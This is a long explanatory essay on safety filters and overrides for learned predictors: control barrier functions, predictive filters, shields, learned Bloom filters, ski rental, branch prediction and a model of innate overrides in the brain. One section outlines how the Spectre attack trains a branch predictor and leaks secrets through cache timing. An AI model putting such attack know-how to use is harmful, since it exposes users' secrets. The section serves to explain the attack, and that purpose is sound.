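Their example of a gap amounts to a boat drifting towards a point-sized rock. The helmsman can steer sideways at up to 1 m/s. If the current can also push sideways at any speed up to 1 m/s, it can cancel every movement, and the boat hits the rock. If the current instead always pushes at exactly 1 m/s, to the left or to the right, the helmsman can avoid the rock. The helmsman first holds straight, so the current carries the boat off the line, and then steers further the same way, which the current can cancel but not reverse. The calculated value is zero in both cases, so the older theorem wrongly counts the second boat as lost. Such errors affect only states exactly on the boundary, and Hirsch and colleagues write that practitioners need not be immediately concerned.

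The computing time and memory needed are a much bigger problem, because they grow exponentially with the number of variables that describe the machine. A grid with 31 points per variable has about 920,000 cells for four variables and 890 million for six. Hsu and colleagues give six variables as the practical limit. Engineers have usually computed the set once, over minutes or hours, and let the machine look up the answer as it ran. The stored answer is no longer valid if the wind or the machine changes beyond the assumed bounds.

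Weekly and Bayen (2026), in *Online Hamilton–Jacobi Reachability Onboard the Robot Control Loop*, made the calculation fast enough to repeat while a robot moves. On a workstation graphics processor, their program solves a four-variable pursuit game on the 920,000-cell grid in 16 milliseconds. At the same speed per cell, six variables would take about 15 seconds, and the usual 12-variable model of a quadcopter is far too large for the program to solve. The grid also only approximates the exact solution in the theorem. In a slower, more precise mode, the program matched the size of a published three-variable set to within 0.04%. That is good evidence that the program is correct, but it doesn't bound the error for a new machine.

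### Control barrier functions

The reachability filter does not intervene until the car reaches the edge of the recoverable set, and then it brakes fully, which can cause chatter. A control barrier function spreads the correction over a longer time. It is a margin *h* that is at least zero throughout a recoverable set. The margin may shrink no faster than γ*h* per second, where γ is a constant the designers choose. The barrier certificates in the previous section applied a limit like this to one fallback, whereas a control barrier function requires only that some available command meets the limit in each state.

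For the car, let *b* be the strongest braking and *u* the acceleration, which is negative when the car brakes. The margin is *h* = *d* − *v*²/(2*b*). The distance changes at the rate −*v* and the speed at the rate *u*, so *h* changes at the rate −*v* − *vu*/*b*. Requiring this to be at least −γ*h* gives

*u* ≤ *b*(γ*h*/*v* − 1).

Suppose the car is travelling at 20 m/s and is 45 m from the lorry, with *b* = 8 m/s². The margin is 45 − 25 = 20 m. With γ = 0.5, the limit is 8 × (10/20 − 1) = −4 m/s², so the filter requires braking of at least 4 m/s². With γ = 1, the limit is zero and the car may coast. When *h* = 0, the limit is −*b* for any γ, so the car must brake fully. The table gives the least braking, in m/s², that the filter allows at 20 m/s.

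| Distance | Margin *h* | γ = 0.5 | γ = 1 | γ = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 m | 40 m | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 55 m | 30 m | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 45 m | 20 m | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| 35 m | 10 m | 6 | 4 | 0 |
| 27 m | 2 m | 7.6 | 7.2 | 4 |
| 25 m | 0 m | 8 | 8 | 8 |

A small γ makes the ride gentler, but the filter then also brakes for a lorry 60 m away that the network might have steered round. A large γ makes the filter behave much like a switch. With γ = 1 and a network that always proposes to hold speed, braking starts at 45 m and rises to about 6.5 m/s², so the car never needs its full braking.

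*Safety filters as a means for ensuring functional safety in data-driven control* (Hess, Piscol and colleagues, 2026) works through a similar case, in which a vehicle that can brake at 5 m/s² approaches an obstacle at 6 m/s. A switching filter starts to brake 3.6 m from the obstacle, while a barrier filter with γ = 2 starts at 6.6 m and brakes less sharply.

If *h* never shrinks faster than γ*h*, it stays at or above *h*₀e^(−γ*t*), where *h*₀ is its starting value and *t* is the time in seconds. This bound shrinks over time but never reaches zero. *Correctness Guarantees for the Composition of Lane Keeping and Adaptive Cruise Control* (2016) gives the general theorem that any controller obeying the limit keeps the machine in the set, provided that its commands don't jump as the state changes.

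For the car, the filter takes the lower of the proposed acceleration and the limit. For a machine with several controls, it minimises the sum of the squared changes to the commands while keeping within the limit. If the commands enter the equations of motion linearly, this is a quadratic program, a standard type of problem that a computer can solve quickly in every control period.

The theorem assumes an exact model, exact measurements and continuous control. A real filter holds each command for a whole period, so Hsu and colleagues require γ to be less than one divided by the length of the period. For the car, whose period is a tenth of a second, γ must be less than 10. At γ = 10, the filter could let the car use its entire margin in one period. If the margin was 2.75 m and the network accelerated at 3 m/s², the filter would pass the command, and one period later the car would have 2 cm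 less than the distance it needs to stop. Even a smaller γ leaves a little error within each period, so practical filters add a small reserve.

When there are disturbances, the proof requires a stronger condition, that some command meets the limit even in the worst case. Combining rules is harder. For example, the lorry ahead may require braking of at least 4 m/s² while a van close behind allows at most 3 m/s². Each margin is valid alone, but no command satisfies both, so the quadratic program has no solution.

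The main difficulty is finding *h*, because no general method exists for most machines. According to Hess and colleagues, functions found by hand rarely cover the whole recoverable set. The tutorial *Safety-critical control for autonomous systems* (2024) builds barrier functions for complicated robots from those of simpler models. Reachability can also supply *h*, because where the value function is smooth, it is itself a control barrier function for the largest recoverable set. The designers then get the gradual braking, but they also have to compute the value function on the grid.

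### Predictive safety filters

A predictive safety filter checks whether the machine can still reach a small set of states already known to be safe, such as a car being parked, so designers don't have to compute a large recoverable set. *Safe exploration of nonlinear dynamical systems* (Wabersich and Zeilinger, 2018) defines the filter as an optimisation problem. The filter searches for a sequence of *N* commands that obeys all the limits, brings the machine into the small set and starts with a command as close as possible to the predictor's proposal. It carries out the first command and repeats the search in the next period.

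The predictive filter resembles Black-Box Simplex, but instead of accepting or rejecting a plan that starts with the exact proposal, it searches for a valid plan whose first command is as close as possible to the proposal. When the car is 26 m from the lorry, that plan starts with braking at 4 m/s² and continues at 8 m/s². The filter brakes late because it minimises only the change to the first command. In the example by Hess and colleagues, it behaves much like a switch based on the largest recoverable set.

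The length of the plan limits the vehicle's speed, because the vehicle must be able to stop before the plan ends. Their filter plans 30 steps of 0.05 seconds, or 1.5 seconds in total, so a vehicle that brakes at 5 m/s² can go no faster than 7.5 m/s. The car in the lorry example needs 25 steps of 0.1 seconds to stop from 20 m/s. With only 20 steps, it could go no faster than 16 m/s.

Sometimes the search has no solution even though it had one a period earlier. The filter then searches for a plan one step shorter. If the model is exact, the unused part of the previous plan is such a plan, so a solution must exist. The filter keeps shortening the plan until a full-length search succeeds or the machine reaches the small safe set, where a simple controller takes over.

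If the model is inexact, the machine drifts away from its plan. Wabersich and Zeilinger therefore tighten the limits for later steps of the plan, to leave room for drift. They prove that for any amount of tightening, the filter can tolerate some level of model error. If the error stays below this level with a given probability and the first search succeeds, the machine obeys its limits for ever with at least that probability. The theorem also assumes that some controller could pull the machine back towards a planned path at a known rate. It does not give the tolerable error as a number.

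The filter was tested on a simulated pendulum that had to learn to swing up from hanging to upright without going more than 5° past the top. The backup plan was always to return to near the hanging position within 20 steps. The tightening, which made the limits about 38% stricter at the end of the plan, was chosen by running many simulations, so the guarantee for this pendulum rests partly on testing. With the filter, the learning program learned the task in 8 attempts without breaking any limits, whereas the same program broke limits when run without it.

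The main practical difficulty is solving the optimisation problem in time. For machines with nonlinear equations, Hess and colleagues name worst-case computing time and solver reliability as open problems. If the solver runs out of time, a machine with an exact model can follow the rest of its old plan, but one with an inexact model would need the path-following controller. The theorem assumes this controller exists, but the designers may not have built it.

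### Safe but stuck

None of these theorems guarantees that the machine will make progress. With γ = 1, after 4 seconds of filtered braking, the car is about 0.4 m from the lorry and still moving forward at about half a metre per second. It keeps slowing and never reaches the lorry. In practice, the designers would measure the distance to a point well short of the lorry. The network still outputs a command to hold speed, the filter still overrides it, and the car stays behind the lorry until the network's command changes.

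A filter can also trap a machine that has a clear way round. Suppose a delivery robot is heading for a door, with a round pillar directly in its path, and the network always commands 1 m/s straight towards the door. Let *h* be the distance to the pillar's surface, with γ = 1. The filter cuts the robot's speed to 0.5 m/s at half a metre from the pillar and to 0.1 m/s at 10 cm, so the robot almost stops in front of it. Control engineers call this a false equilibrium, a resting point that the filter creates away from the goal.

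The robot can get stuck because the filter makes the smallest change that protects the margin. That change points directly away from the obstacle, so the filter can slow the robot or push it back but never adds sideways movement. This rarely matters with a round pillar. If the robot arrives 1° to one side, the network's own command includes a sideways speed of about 1.5 cm/s, which increases as the robot slides round. A long flat wall is worse because, wherever the robot starts, the network's sideways commands draw it to the point on the wall nearest the door, and it stays there.

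This is consistent with the result that a perfect filter doesn't reduce performance, because that result concerns the best predictor for the filtered machine. That predictor would steer round the pillar, since driving straight at it gets nowhere. A network designed without the filter wouldn't necessarily do so. Some planners take the filter into account. Hsu and colleagues describe one that responded to a radio-controlled car edging towards its own car by swerving gently before the filter had to act.

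Worst-case assumptions about people can also make a robot stop moving, which roboticists call the "freezing robot" problem. If any pedestrian might step in any direction at any moment, standing still may be the only acceptable command for a robot in a crowd. Hsu and colleagues mention prototype self-driving cars that took the exit from a motorway because they couldn't find a safe gap to merge into. Engineers can guard against a narrower range of behaviour, for example by predicting what people will do, but the guarantee then fails when someone does something the prediction ruled out.

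### When the certificate is a neural network

A function such as *h* that proves a machine safe is called a certificate, and researchers increasingly train neural networks as certificates for machines too complicated for the methods above. The barrier theorem applies to any *h*, including a trained network, that meets the condition in every state of the set. Damare and colleagues used an optimisation program to verify that some small networks met the condition. Hsu and colleagues stress that without such a check, the filter comes with no guarantee.

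Small errors in the network's estimate of the margin can cause a crash. If the network overstates the car's margin by 2 m everywhere and γ = 1, the car hits the lorry at about 4 m/s. Errors in slope can be worse, because the filter uses the rate at which *h* changes. At 20 m/s, each extra metre per second reduces the true margin by 2.5 m. If the network gives the right margin at the edge of the set but puts this reduction at 5 m, the filter overestimates how much margin braking saves and accepts braking at 4 m/s² when the car needs 8 m/s².

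Some methods offer a probability of safety instead of a proof. One kind assumes the machine will meet the same mix of conditions as in training, which is hard to establish for rare events. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Confidence-Based Filters*, Curi, Lederer and colleagues (2022) train the fallback by reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards or costs. Their filter makes the smallest change to the output that keeps the trained fallback's expected cost low enough under every plausible model of the machine. If one of those models matches the real machine and the expected cost falls as required, the machine stays safe with high probability for a fixed number of steps.

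The safety guarantee cannot in general last for ever if random disturbances have no upper bound, because a large enough one will eventually push the machine out of any bounded set. Small risks also accumulate. A car that checks ten times a second makes 36,000 checks an hour. If each step has an independent one-in-a-million chance of failure, the probability of failure is about 3.5% over one hour and 97% over 100 hours. Wabersich and Zeilinger could make a claim about all future time because their uncertainty concerned properties of the machine that do not change from one step to the next.

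A designer can also leave the network unverified and check its plan at each step, as Black-Box Simplex does. In *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically*, Henzinger, Kueffner and Yu (2025) check the certificate itself while the machine runs. Checking along a single path requires testing about 100 points, whereas checking in advance on a grid with 100 points for each of six variables requires testing a trillion, most of which the machine will never visit.

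The machine's future path is unknown, so their monitor first calculates a region that contains every state the machine could reach in the near future. It then checks the certificate's conditions throughout the region and warns if they fail anywhere. They apply this to networks made of ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive inputs through unchanged. Wherever the same units are active, the network is linear, which makes the check much easier. In a case study of a satellite rendezvous, they report that the monitor detected faulty certificates with little extra computation.

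Henzinger and colleagues prove that when the monitor gives no warning, the certificate is valid for at least a chosen time ahead, such as the time a vehicle needs to stop. The proof assumes that the region contains the machine's future states, that the verifier is correct, and that the designers verified the first stretch in advance. Each check must also cover the chosen time plus two periods and finish within one period.

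For the car, that means looking 2.7 seconds ahead. If the monitor makes no assumptions about the network's commands, the region has to include every position up to 65 m ahead and every speed from 0 to 28 m/s. A region this large can easily contain a faulty state that the car would never have entered, which causes a false alarm.

The proof also covers only the warning. When the certificate fails, the machine needs a fail-safe response whose safety does not depend on that certificate, such as braking to a stop on a road known to be clear.

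## Proofs for discrete choices and for computation

A barrier function can halve a robot's speed, but many decisions, such as which door a robot goes through or whether a traffic light is red or green, have no intermediate option. For these decisions, designers use a shield, which blocks any action that would leave it unable to enforce the safety rule.

*Shield Synthesis* (Bloem, Könighofer and colleagues, 2015) introduced shields for electronic designs that are too complicated to verify. Its example is a controller for the traffic lights where a farm road crosses a highway. The controller may respond to queues, pedestrians and the weather, but its shield enforces only three rules: the two roads never have green together, both have red when an emergency vehicle approaches, and both have red for at least one step before green passes from one road to the other. *Safe Reinforcement Learning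 via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) adapted the method to programs that learn by trial and error.

### Computing a shield

The designers first write the rule in temporal logic, a notation for statements about sequences of events. G means "always" and X means "at the next step". If *h* stands for green on the highway and *f* for green on the farm road, G ¬(*h* ∧ *f*) means the two roads are never green at the same time. G(*h* → X ¬*f*) means whenever the highway has green, the farm road does not have green at the next step. A program converts the formulas into an automaton, a small machine that stores as much of the past as the rule needs, such as which road has just had green.

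The designers also write an abstract model of the environment, which lists everything that could happen after each action. They can leave out anything that doesn't affect the rule, such as where a robot is going.

The program then combines the automaton and the model into a game. In each round, the controller picks an action and the environment responds with any result the model allows. The program solves the game with the same backward marking as in Hamilton–Jacobi reachability, starting from the states that break the rule. The shield allows an action only if every result the action can have is an unmarked state. The number of states is finite, so the answer is exact for the model. According to the review article *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, the computing time grows only in proportion to the size of the game, but a realistic model can have very many states.

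The review uses the example of a delivery drone in a southwest wind, and a similar example can be set up on a small grid. Columns are numbered from west to east, and rows are lettered from south (A) to north (D). A building fills cells 5A, 5B and 5C. The wind is too strong for the drone to hover or to fly south or west, so at each step it flies one cell north or one cell east. A gust can turn either move into a diagonal move to the northeast.

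On its first pass the program marks 4A and 4B. From 4B, for example, flying east hits the building, and flying north also hits it if there is a gust. On the second pass the program marks 3A, because either move from there could end in 4B. The third pass marks nothing new. The table shows the moves the shield allows.

| Row | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 | Column 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D | north, east | north, east | north, east | open air |
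| C | north, east | north, east | north | building |
| B | north, east | north | marked | building |
| A | north | marked | marked | building |

In 3A, a free cell still separates the drone from the building. Flying north would usually get the drone to safety, but two gusts in a row would push it to 4B and then into 5C.

The safety proof is the same induction as for Simplex, because every unmarked cell has at least one move that leads only to unmarked cells.

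Alshiekh and colleagues also prove that their shields interfere as little as possible. A shield blocks an action only if, in some environment consistent with the model, that action would leave a chance of breaking the rule no matter what the controller did next. Recoverable sets derived from Lyapunov functions have no such theorem.

### Rules about time, and wrong models

A rule can also limit how soon the controller can switch again. Alshiekh and colleagues describe a hot-water tank that holds 100 litres. While the inlet valve is open, 1 to 2 litres flow in each second. Up to 1 litre flows out each second, whether the valve is open or closed. The tank must not overflow or run dry, and the valve must stay open or closed for three seconds after each switch.

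The shield does not let the controller open the valve when the tank holds more than 93 litres, since three seconds of inflow at the maximum rate would fill a tank holding 94. It also keeps the valve open until the level reaches 4 litres, because three seconds without inflow could empty a tank holding 3. The combined game has 602 states, and the program computed the shield in less than a second.

All of this depends on the model's flow rates being correct. If a pipe bursts and 3 litres flow out each second, the tank can run dry even if the shield works as designed. In this construction, an observation that contradicts the model counts as a win for the controller, so from then on the shield allows every action. Designers who want protection after that have to add a separate fallback, such as shutting the system down.

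Returning control after an override also needs care. Bloem and colleagues let their shield change the traffic controller's output for at most *k* consecutive steps after a violation, where the designers choose *k*. If the controller breaks a rule again during those steps, the shield enters a fail-safe mode, in which it still enforces the rules but no longer tries to keep its changes small.

A learner trained behind a shield isn't necessarily safe without it. If the shield replaces each unsafe action and the learner gets the reward for the replacement, training doesn't penalize the learner for proposing unsafe actions. Alshiekh and colleagues therefore keep the shield running after training.

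### Shields that accept some risk

An absolute shield treats a rare gust the same as a common one. If the drone starts in 3A, no action is certain to be safe, so the method provides no shield. A probabilistic shield uses a model with probabilities and blocks only actions that are too risky.

Suppose each step has a 1 in 20 chance of a gust. From 4B, the drone's safest move is north, which has a 5% risk of hitting the building. From 3A, flying north leads to a crash only if two gusts come in a row, a risk of 0.25%. Flying east from 3A has a risk of about 9.5%, even if the drone then makes the safest choices. A shield with a limit of 1% would allow north from 3A and block east. It would also let the drone fly east from 2A, where the risk is only about 0.24%, although the absolute shield forbids that move.

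Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues (2018), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields*, instead compare each action with the safest one available. Their shield blocks an action if its risk is more than 1/δ times the lowest risk, where δ is a number between 0 and 1. This always leaves at least one action available. But in 2A, where flying north carries no risk, the shield blocks flying east, even though its risk is only 0.24%.

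Both kinds of probabilistic shield calculate the risk of an action assuming that every later choice will be the safest one, so neither limits the total risk that the predictor takes. Suppose a drone's route has ten shortcuts, each with a 4% risk of a crash and a safe road beside it. A shield with a 5% limit allows each shortcut, because the drone could still avoid all the others. If the predictor takes all ten shortcuts, the drone has about a 34% chance of crashing. Jansen and colleagues acknowledge that a series of bad choices can break the rule with high probability.

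The calculation usually covers only a fixed number of steps, because small risks accumulate over time. Jansen and colleagues looked ten steps ahead in Pac-Man, where the player has to avoid ghosts. With one ghost in a small maze, the shield raised the share of games won during training from 4% to 84%. With four ghosts in a large maze, the program won no games with or without the shield. The shield improved its score, but looking ten steps ahead was not enough to keep the player from being surrounded.

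Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026), in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*, prove that for any risk limit strictly between 0 and 1, there are environments in which no shield can both keep every controller within the limit and avoid interfering with every acceptable controller. An MDP, or Markov decision process, is a model in which each action leads to the next state with known probabilities.

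Their proof reduces to a simple case. Suppose the wind carries a drone into one of two courtyards with equal probability. Each courtyard has a safe exit and an exit that always causes a crash, and the risk limit is 50%. A controller that takes the bad exit only in the left courtyard is within the limit, and so is one that takes it only in the right courtyard. To leave both controllers alone, the shield has to allow both bad exits. But then it also allows a controller that takes the bad exit in either courtyard, which crashes every time. On any one flight, the shield receives the controller's choice in only one courtyard, so it cannot determine which kind of controller is flying the drone.

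A safe shield therefore has to fix in advance where the controller may take risks, for example only in the left courtyard. Heck and colleagues build such shields from records of past behaviour. Their program starts with a shield that allows only the safest actions. It adds a recorded choice if even the worst controller the shield would then allow stays within the limit. They show that updating the shield at every step can allow unsafe controllers, so the shield may change only between runs.

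### Learned Bloom filters

Some overrides protect the correctness of an answer. A browser that warns about phishing sites has to check each web address against a long list, which a Bloom filter can store compactly. The filter is a row of bits that all start at 0. For each address on the list, the program uses several hash functions, which turn text into numbers, to pick positions in the row, and sets the bits there to 1. To look up an address, it finds that address's positions in the same way and checks the bits. If any bit is 0, the address is not on the list. If all are 1, the address is probably on the list, but other addresses may have set the same bits. The filter therefore gives some false positives, but it never misses an address on the list.

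In *The Case for Learned Index Structures*, Kraska and colleagues (2017) put a trained classifier in front of a backup Bloom filter. The classifier scores each address and classifies it as stored if the score reaches a threshold. When the designers build the system, they run every stored address through the classifier and add the ones it misses to the backup filter. During a lookup, the system accepts any positive result from the classifier but checks negative results against the backup filter, which can change them to positive.

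The system never answers "no" for a stored address. If the classifier recognises the address, the system answers "yes". If the classifier misses it, the backup contains it and answers "yes". This proof holds however bad the classifier is, provided the classifier does not change after the designers build the backup. A retrained classifier may miss addresses that the old backup does not contain.

The design is meant to save memory. Mitzenmacher and Vassilvitskii (2020), in *Algorithms with Predictions*, give the false-positive rate of a Bloom filter with *n* items, *m* bits and *k* hash functions as about (1 − e^(−*kn*/*m*))^*k*. The rate is lowest when *k* = (*m*/*n*) ln 2, where it equals 2^(−*k*). A filter with false-positive rate *p* therefore needs −ln *p*/(ln 2)² bits per item. For a rate of 1%, that is 9.6 bits, so a million addresses take about 1.20 MB.

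Suppose the classifier misses 40% of the million addresses, so the backup has to hold 400,000. If the classifier wrongly accepts 0.5% of other addresses and the backup wrongly accepts 0.5% of those that reach it, the total false-positive rate is 0.005 + 0.995 × 0.005, or just under 1%. With a false-positive rate of 0.5%, the backup needs 11.0 bits per address, or 0.55 MB. The design saves memory if the classifier takes up less than about 0.65 MB.

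Kraska and colleagues tested the design on 1.7 million phishing addresses. Their network took up only 0.026 MB but missed 55% of the addresses. The whole system needed 1.31 MB, compared with 2.04 MB for an ordinary filter with a 1% false-positive rate.

The false-positive rate has a much weaker guarantee. *A Model for Learned Bloom Filters, and Optimizing by Sandwiching* (Mitzenmacher, 2019) shows that it depends on which addresses people look up. An ordinary Bloom filter has about the same rate on any test set chosen independently of its hash functions, but a learned filter's measured rate predicts its future rate only if future lookups resemble the test set. If users start visiting harmless sites whose addresses look like phishing, the classifier might wrongly flag 5% of the harmless addresses they look up instead of 0.5%, and the total false-positive rate would rise to about 5.5%.

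The harm from a false positive depends on the list. With a list of phishing sites, a false positive causes an unnecessary warning. *Adversary Resilient Learned Bloom Filters* (2024) gives the example of a list of trusted email senders, where a false positive lets spam through. An attacker can search for addresses that produce false positives, and the proof about stored items does not protect against this.

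### Limiting the cost of a bad prediction

In other problems, the system can't check a prediction until it is too late, but it can limit the harm from a wrong one. In the standard example, ski rental, a skier can rent skis for 1 a day or buy them for 100, without knowing how many days the season will last. A skier who knew would pay the number of days or 100, whichever is lower.

Without a prediction, the skier can rent for 99 days and buy on day 100. This costs at most 199, just under twice the best possible cost. If the skier simply trusts a prediction, the loss has no limit. A skier who expects 50 days, and so always rents, pays 1,000 if the season lasts 1,000 days, ten times the best possible cost.

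Kumar, Purohit and Svitkina (2024), in *Improving Online Algorithms via ML Predictions*, which extends a 2018 conference paper, use a number λ between 0 and 1 to set how far to trust the prediction. A smaller λ means more trust. If the prediction is at least 100 days, the skier buys at the start of day 100λ. If it is less, the skier waits until day 100/λ. (When these are not whole numbers, the skier rounds up.)

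Suppose the prediction is right. If the season lasts at least 100 days, the skier pays 100 for the skis and less than 100λ in rent, so the total is less than 1 + λ times the best cost of 100. If the season is shorter, the skier rents throughout, which is the best choice. The cost is therefore at most 1 + λ times the best. This holds as long as the prediction is on the correct side of 100.

There are two ways for a wrong prediction to do the most damage:

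- The prediction is long, but the season ends on day 100λ, just after the skier has bought. The skier has paid nearly 100 + 100λ, while renting would have cost 100λ. The ratio is less than 1 + 1/λ.
- The prediction is short, but the season reaches day 100/λ. The skier has paid nearly 100/λ in rent and then 100 for the skis, while buying at once would have cost 100. The ratio is again less than 1 + 1/λ.

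With λ = 0.5, the skier buys on day 50 or day 200. If the prediction is correct, the skier pays at most 149 when the best possible cost is 100, within the bound of 1.5 times the best. In the worst cases, the skier pays 149 instead of 50 or 299 instead of 100, both just under the bound of 3 times the best.

| λ | Bound if the prediction is right | Bound at worst |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 3 |
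| 0.2 | 1.2 | 6 |
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 11 |

Researchers call the bound for a correct prediction *consistency* and the worst-case bound *robustness*. In *Optimal Robustness-Consistency Trade-offs for Learning-Augmented Online Algorithms*, Wei and Zhang (2020) proved that no deterministic rule can improve one of these bounds without worsening the other. Choosing the purchase day at random does better on average. For λ = 0.5, the randomised rule of Kumar and colleagues has a consistency of about 1.27 and a robustness of about 2.61, both for expected cost.

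The fixed rule acts as an override here, because it makes the skier buy on day 200 even if the predictor still expects the season to end the next day. The proof requires the prices to be known and constant, but it doesn't require a model of the weather or of the predictor's errors. If the price of skis could triple by day 200, the bound of 3 would no longer hold.

### Branch prediction and Spectre

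Processors use predictions billions of times a second. Programs often reach a branch, where the next instruction depends on a condition, such as whether a number is less than 10. The processor may have to wait for that number to arrive from memory. To avoid waiting, it starts work on the path chosen by a branch predictor, which usually guesses from what the same branch did before. When the number arrives, the processor checks the guess. It keeps the work if the guess was right, and otherwise discards it and takes the other path (*A New Doctrine for Hardware Security*, 2020).

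A correctly built processor produces the same results as it would without guessing, however bad its predictor is. A bad predictor only makes the program slower. This guarantee is stronger than those for cars and robots, because the processor checks every guess exactly and can undo all of its effects on the results.

Early in 2018, researchers announced Spectre, a family of attacks that exploit effects the processor does not undo. *SoK* (2021), a review of software defences, gives an example in which a program checks that a position lies within a list before reading from it. The attacker calls the program many times with valid positions, which trains the branch predictor to predict that the check will pass. The attacker then supplies a position beyond the end of the list, where a secret is stored. The processor predicts that the position is valid, reads the secret and uses its value to choose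 another place in memory to read. It then detects the wrong prediction and discards the work.

But the second read has left a copy of that memory in the cache, a small, fast store close to the processor. The discarded secret determined which location the processor read, so an attacker can work out the secret by timing later reads to find which location has become faster to read. *Spectre Attacks* (2018) reports that the flaw affected Intel, AMD and ARM processors used in billions of devices.

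The guarantee about results still held during these attacks, because the program gave the same answers as it would have without guessing. But it did not cover the cache or read times, and other security measures relied on those not revealing secrets. Similarly, a proof that the braking rule always keeps the car from hitting the lorry ahead does not cover a van hitting the car from behind when it brakes.

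### When the system can check before it acts

The proofs for the Bloom filter and the branch predictor are simpler than the car's because they need no model of the outside world. They rely on assumptions about the program or the chip, which engineers designed and can inspect. Faulty memory could still break the guarantees, but they don't depend on anything like whether a road is unexpectedly wet.

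Browsers and processors can also delay the effect of a prediction. The browser checks the backup filter before it treats an address as harmless, and the processor checks the condition before it makes its guessed results final. A car or a robot can't take back a move, so its override has to rely on a model to predict where the move will lead.

The skier cannot get the rent back either, but each day of wrong renting adds only 1 to the bill, so a fixed rule can limit the loss to a known amount. In a car, an extra tenth of a second at full speed can determine whether it stops in time or hits the lorry. Software also loses its advantage once its output has effects elsewhere. A rule check on a software agent can stop an email before it is sent, but can't unsend it after someone has read it.

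## A model of innate overrides in the brain

Food digests faster if the enzymes are ready when it arrives, so the body has to predict when to start making them. Steven Byrnes, a physicist who now works on AI safety, uses this example to explain how he thinks the brain combines learned prediction with innate circuits. In his model, a learned predictor controls enzyme production by default, and an innate circuit takes over when the prediction is clearly wrong. Unlike the braking rule in the car, the innate circuit also trains the predictor each time it takes over.

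No theorem says that this arrangement keeps an animal safe. It is a hypothesis about real brains, and most of its details are untested.

### Two subsystems

Byrnes divides the brain by whether its parts "learn from scratch", meaning that their outputs are useless early in life and become useful through experience. In *[Intro to brain-like-AGI safety] 3. Two subsystems*, he calls the parts that do the Learning Subsystem. They make up more than 90% of the human brain, including the cortex, hippocampus, striatum, amygdala and cerebellum. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024) gives his rough estimate as 96%. The rest, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, is the Steering Subsystem. The genome wires it with fixed rules, such as getting goosebumps when cold, or contracting particular muscles and releasing particular hormones to vomit. The Steering Subsystem also sends training signals to the Learning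 Subsystem.

The Steering Subsystem has its own senses. Mice apparently have a brainstem circuit that detects an expanding dark shape overhead, often a bird, and connects directly to a circuit for running away. The visual cortex may also learn to recognise such shapes, but the genome cannot specify in advance which cortical neurons will do so, so it cannot wire them to the escape circuit. The collision checker that Bansal and colleagues designed is similarly independent of the neural network.

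This separation also limits the innate circuits. They can react to pain, cold or food in the mouth, but they have no direct access to learned concepts such as debt or soy sauce. For a debt to affect them, a learned circuit has to turn it into a signal they are wired to receive.

### The short-term predictor

The basic component of the model is a circuit that Byrnes calls a short-term predictor. Suppose a golfer often hears a shout of "Fore!" half a second before a ball hits him in the face. The predictor's *context* is a large number of signals about what he is seeing, hearing and thinking, most of them irrelevant. Its *output* is a command to flinch. Its *supervisor* is a signal from an innate circuit that indicates, after the blow, that he should have flinched.

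In the simplest version, the predictor strengthens its connections from any context signals that tend to be active about 0.3 seconds before the supervisor becomes active. (Byrnes chose 0.3 seconds only for illustration.) After enough blows, the shout alone makes the golfer flinch.

This is supervised learning, because the training signal specifies what the output should have been. A reward signal would indicate only that things had gone badly, and the golfer would have to find the right response by trial and error. Supervision is possible because an innate circuit can easily detect a blow to the face after it happens.

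An innate circuit could also trigger a flinch directly when something in view grows rapidly. This circuit would work from birth, whereas the predictor has to learn from painful experience. But the predictor can use cues that none of the golfer's ancestors encountered, such as the low ceiling of one cave. Byrnes sees no reason an animal should not have both.

### A loop with a switch

A warning of 0.3 seconds is too short for digestion. Byrnes's solution is to train the predictor on its own output most of the time. An innate circuit switches between two modes. In "defer-to-predictor mode", the predictor's output sets enzyme production and also serves as the predictor's training signal. In "override mode", a command from the innate circuit replaces the predictor's output in both roles.

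| Situation | Mode | Enzyme production | Training signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| No clear evidence either way | Defer to predictor | Whatever the predictor proposes | The predictor's own output a moment later |
| Food has arrived and there are too few enzymes | Override | Forced on | "On" |
| Production has gone on for a long time and no food has come | Override | Forced off | "Off" |

The monitor needs only a way to detect food, a way to detect enzymes and a timer. Byrnes says he knows nothing about real digestive enzymes and uses them only as an example. He thinks the brain has dozens to hundreds of such loops for involuntary reactions, including salivation, goosebumps and the release of cortisol, a stress hormone. People cannot salivate on command the way they can wiggle a thumb, which he takes as a sign that innate circuits train each of these reactions separately.

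Byrnes applies the same loop to motivation. Suppose a woman who feels cold goes upstairs to fetch a sweater. Once she has it on, innate circuits detect the warmth and override the predictor, marking the result as good. During the 30 seconds on the stairs, the circuits detect no warmth and do not override the predictor, so its favourable output keeps her walking.

### What each mode teaches

Let *F*(*c*) be the predictor's output in context *c*, *S* the training signal and α the learning rate. A simple learning rule is

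*F*(*c*) ← *F*(*c*) + α(*S* − *F*(*c*)).

Suppose the output is 1.0, the innate circuit forces production to 0, and α is 0.3. The first update moves the output 30% of the way to 0, which leaves 0.7. If the override continues, the next four updates give 0.49, 0.34, 0.24 and 0.17. Even a few seconds of override can change the predictor a great deal. When the innate circuit returns control to the predictor, the training signal becomes the predictor's own output, 0.17. The error is then zero, so the predictor learns nothing and its output stays at 0.17, even for hours, as long as the context stays the same.

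When the context changes, the predictor can also learn without an override, because the output in the new context becomes the training signal for the old one. For example, someone rides a bus to a restaurant, and the output starts at 0 in both places. When the food comes, an override forces production to 10, and the output for the restaurant rises to 3. The output for the bus is still 0, because the output for the restaurant was 0 when the person walked in. On the second visit, the output for the bus rises to 0.9, which is 30% of 3, and the output for the restaurant rises to 5.1. Computer scientists call this correction of each prediction towards the next one *temporal-difference learning*.

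Learning this way can be very slow. If every 0.3 seconds were a separate context, a warning ten minutes before a meal would have to be learned backward through 2,000 contexts. Byrnes argues that learning can be faster because contexts overlap. The thought "I'm getting lunch" is active both on the bus and at the first bite. An override at the first bite strengthens the connection from that thought to enzyme production, and the same connection is active on the next bus ride, so one lunch may be enough to make a difference.

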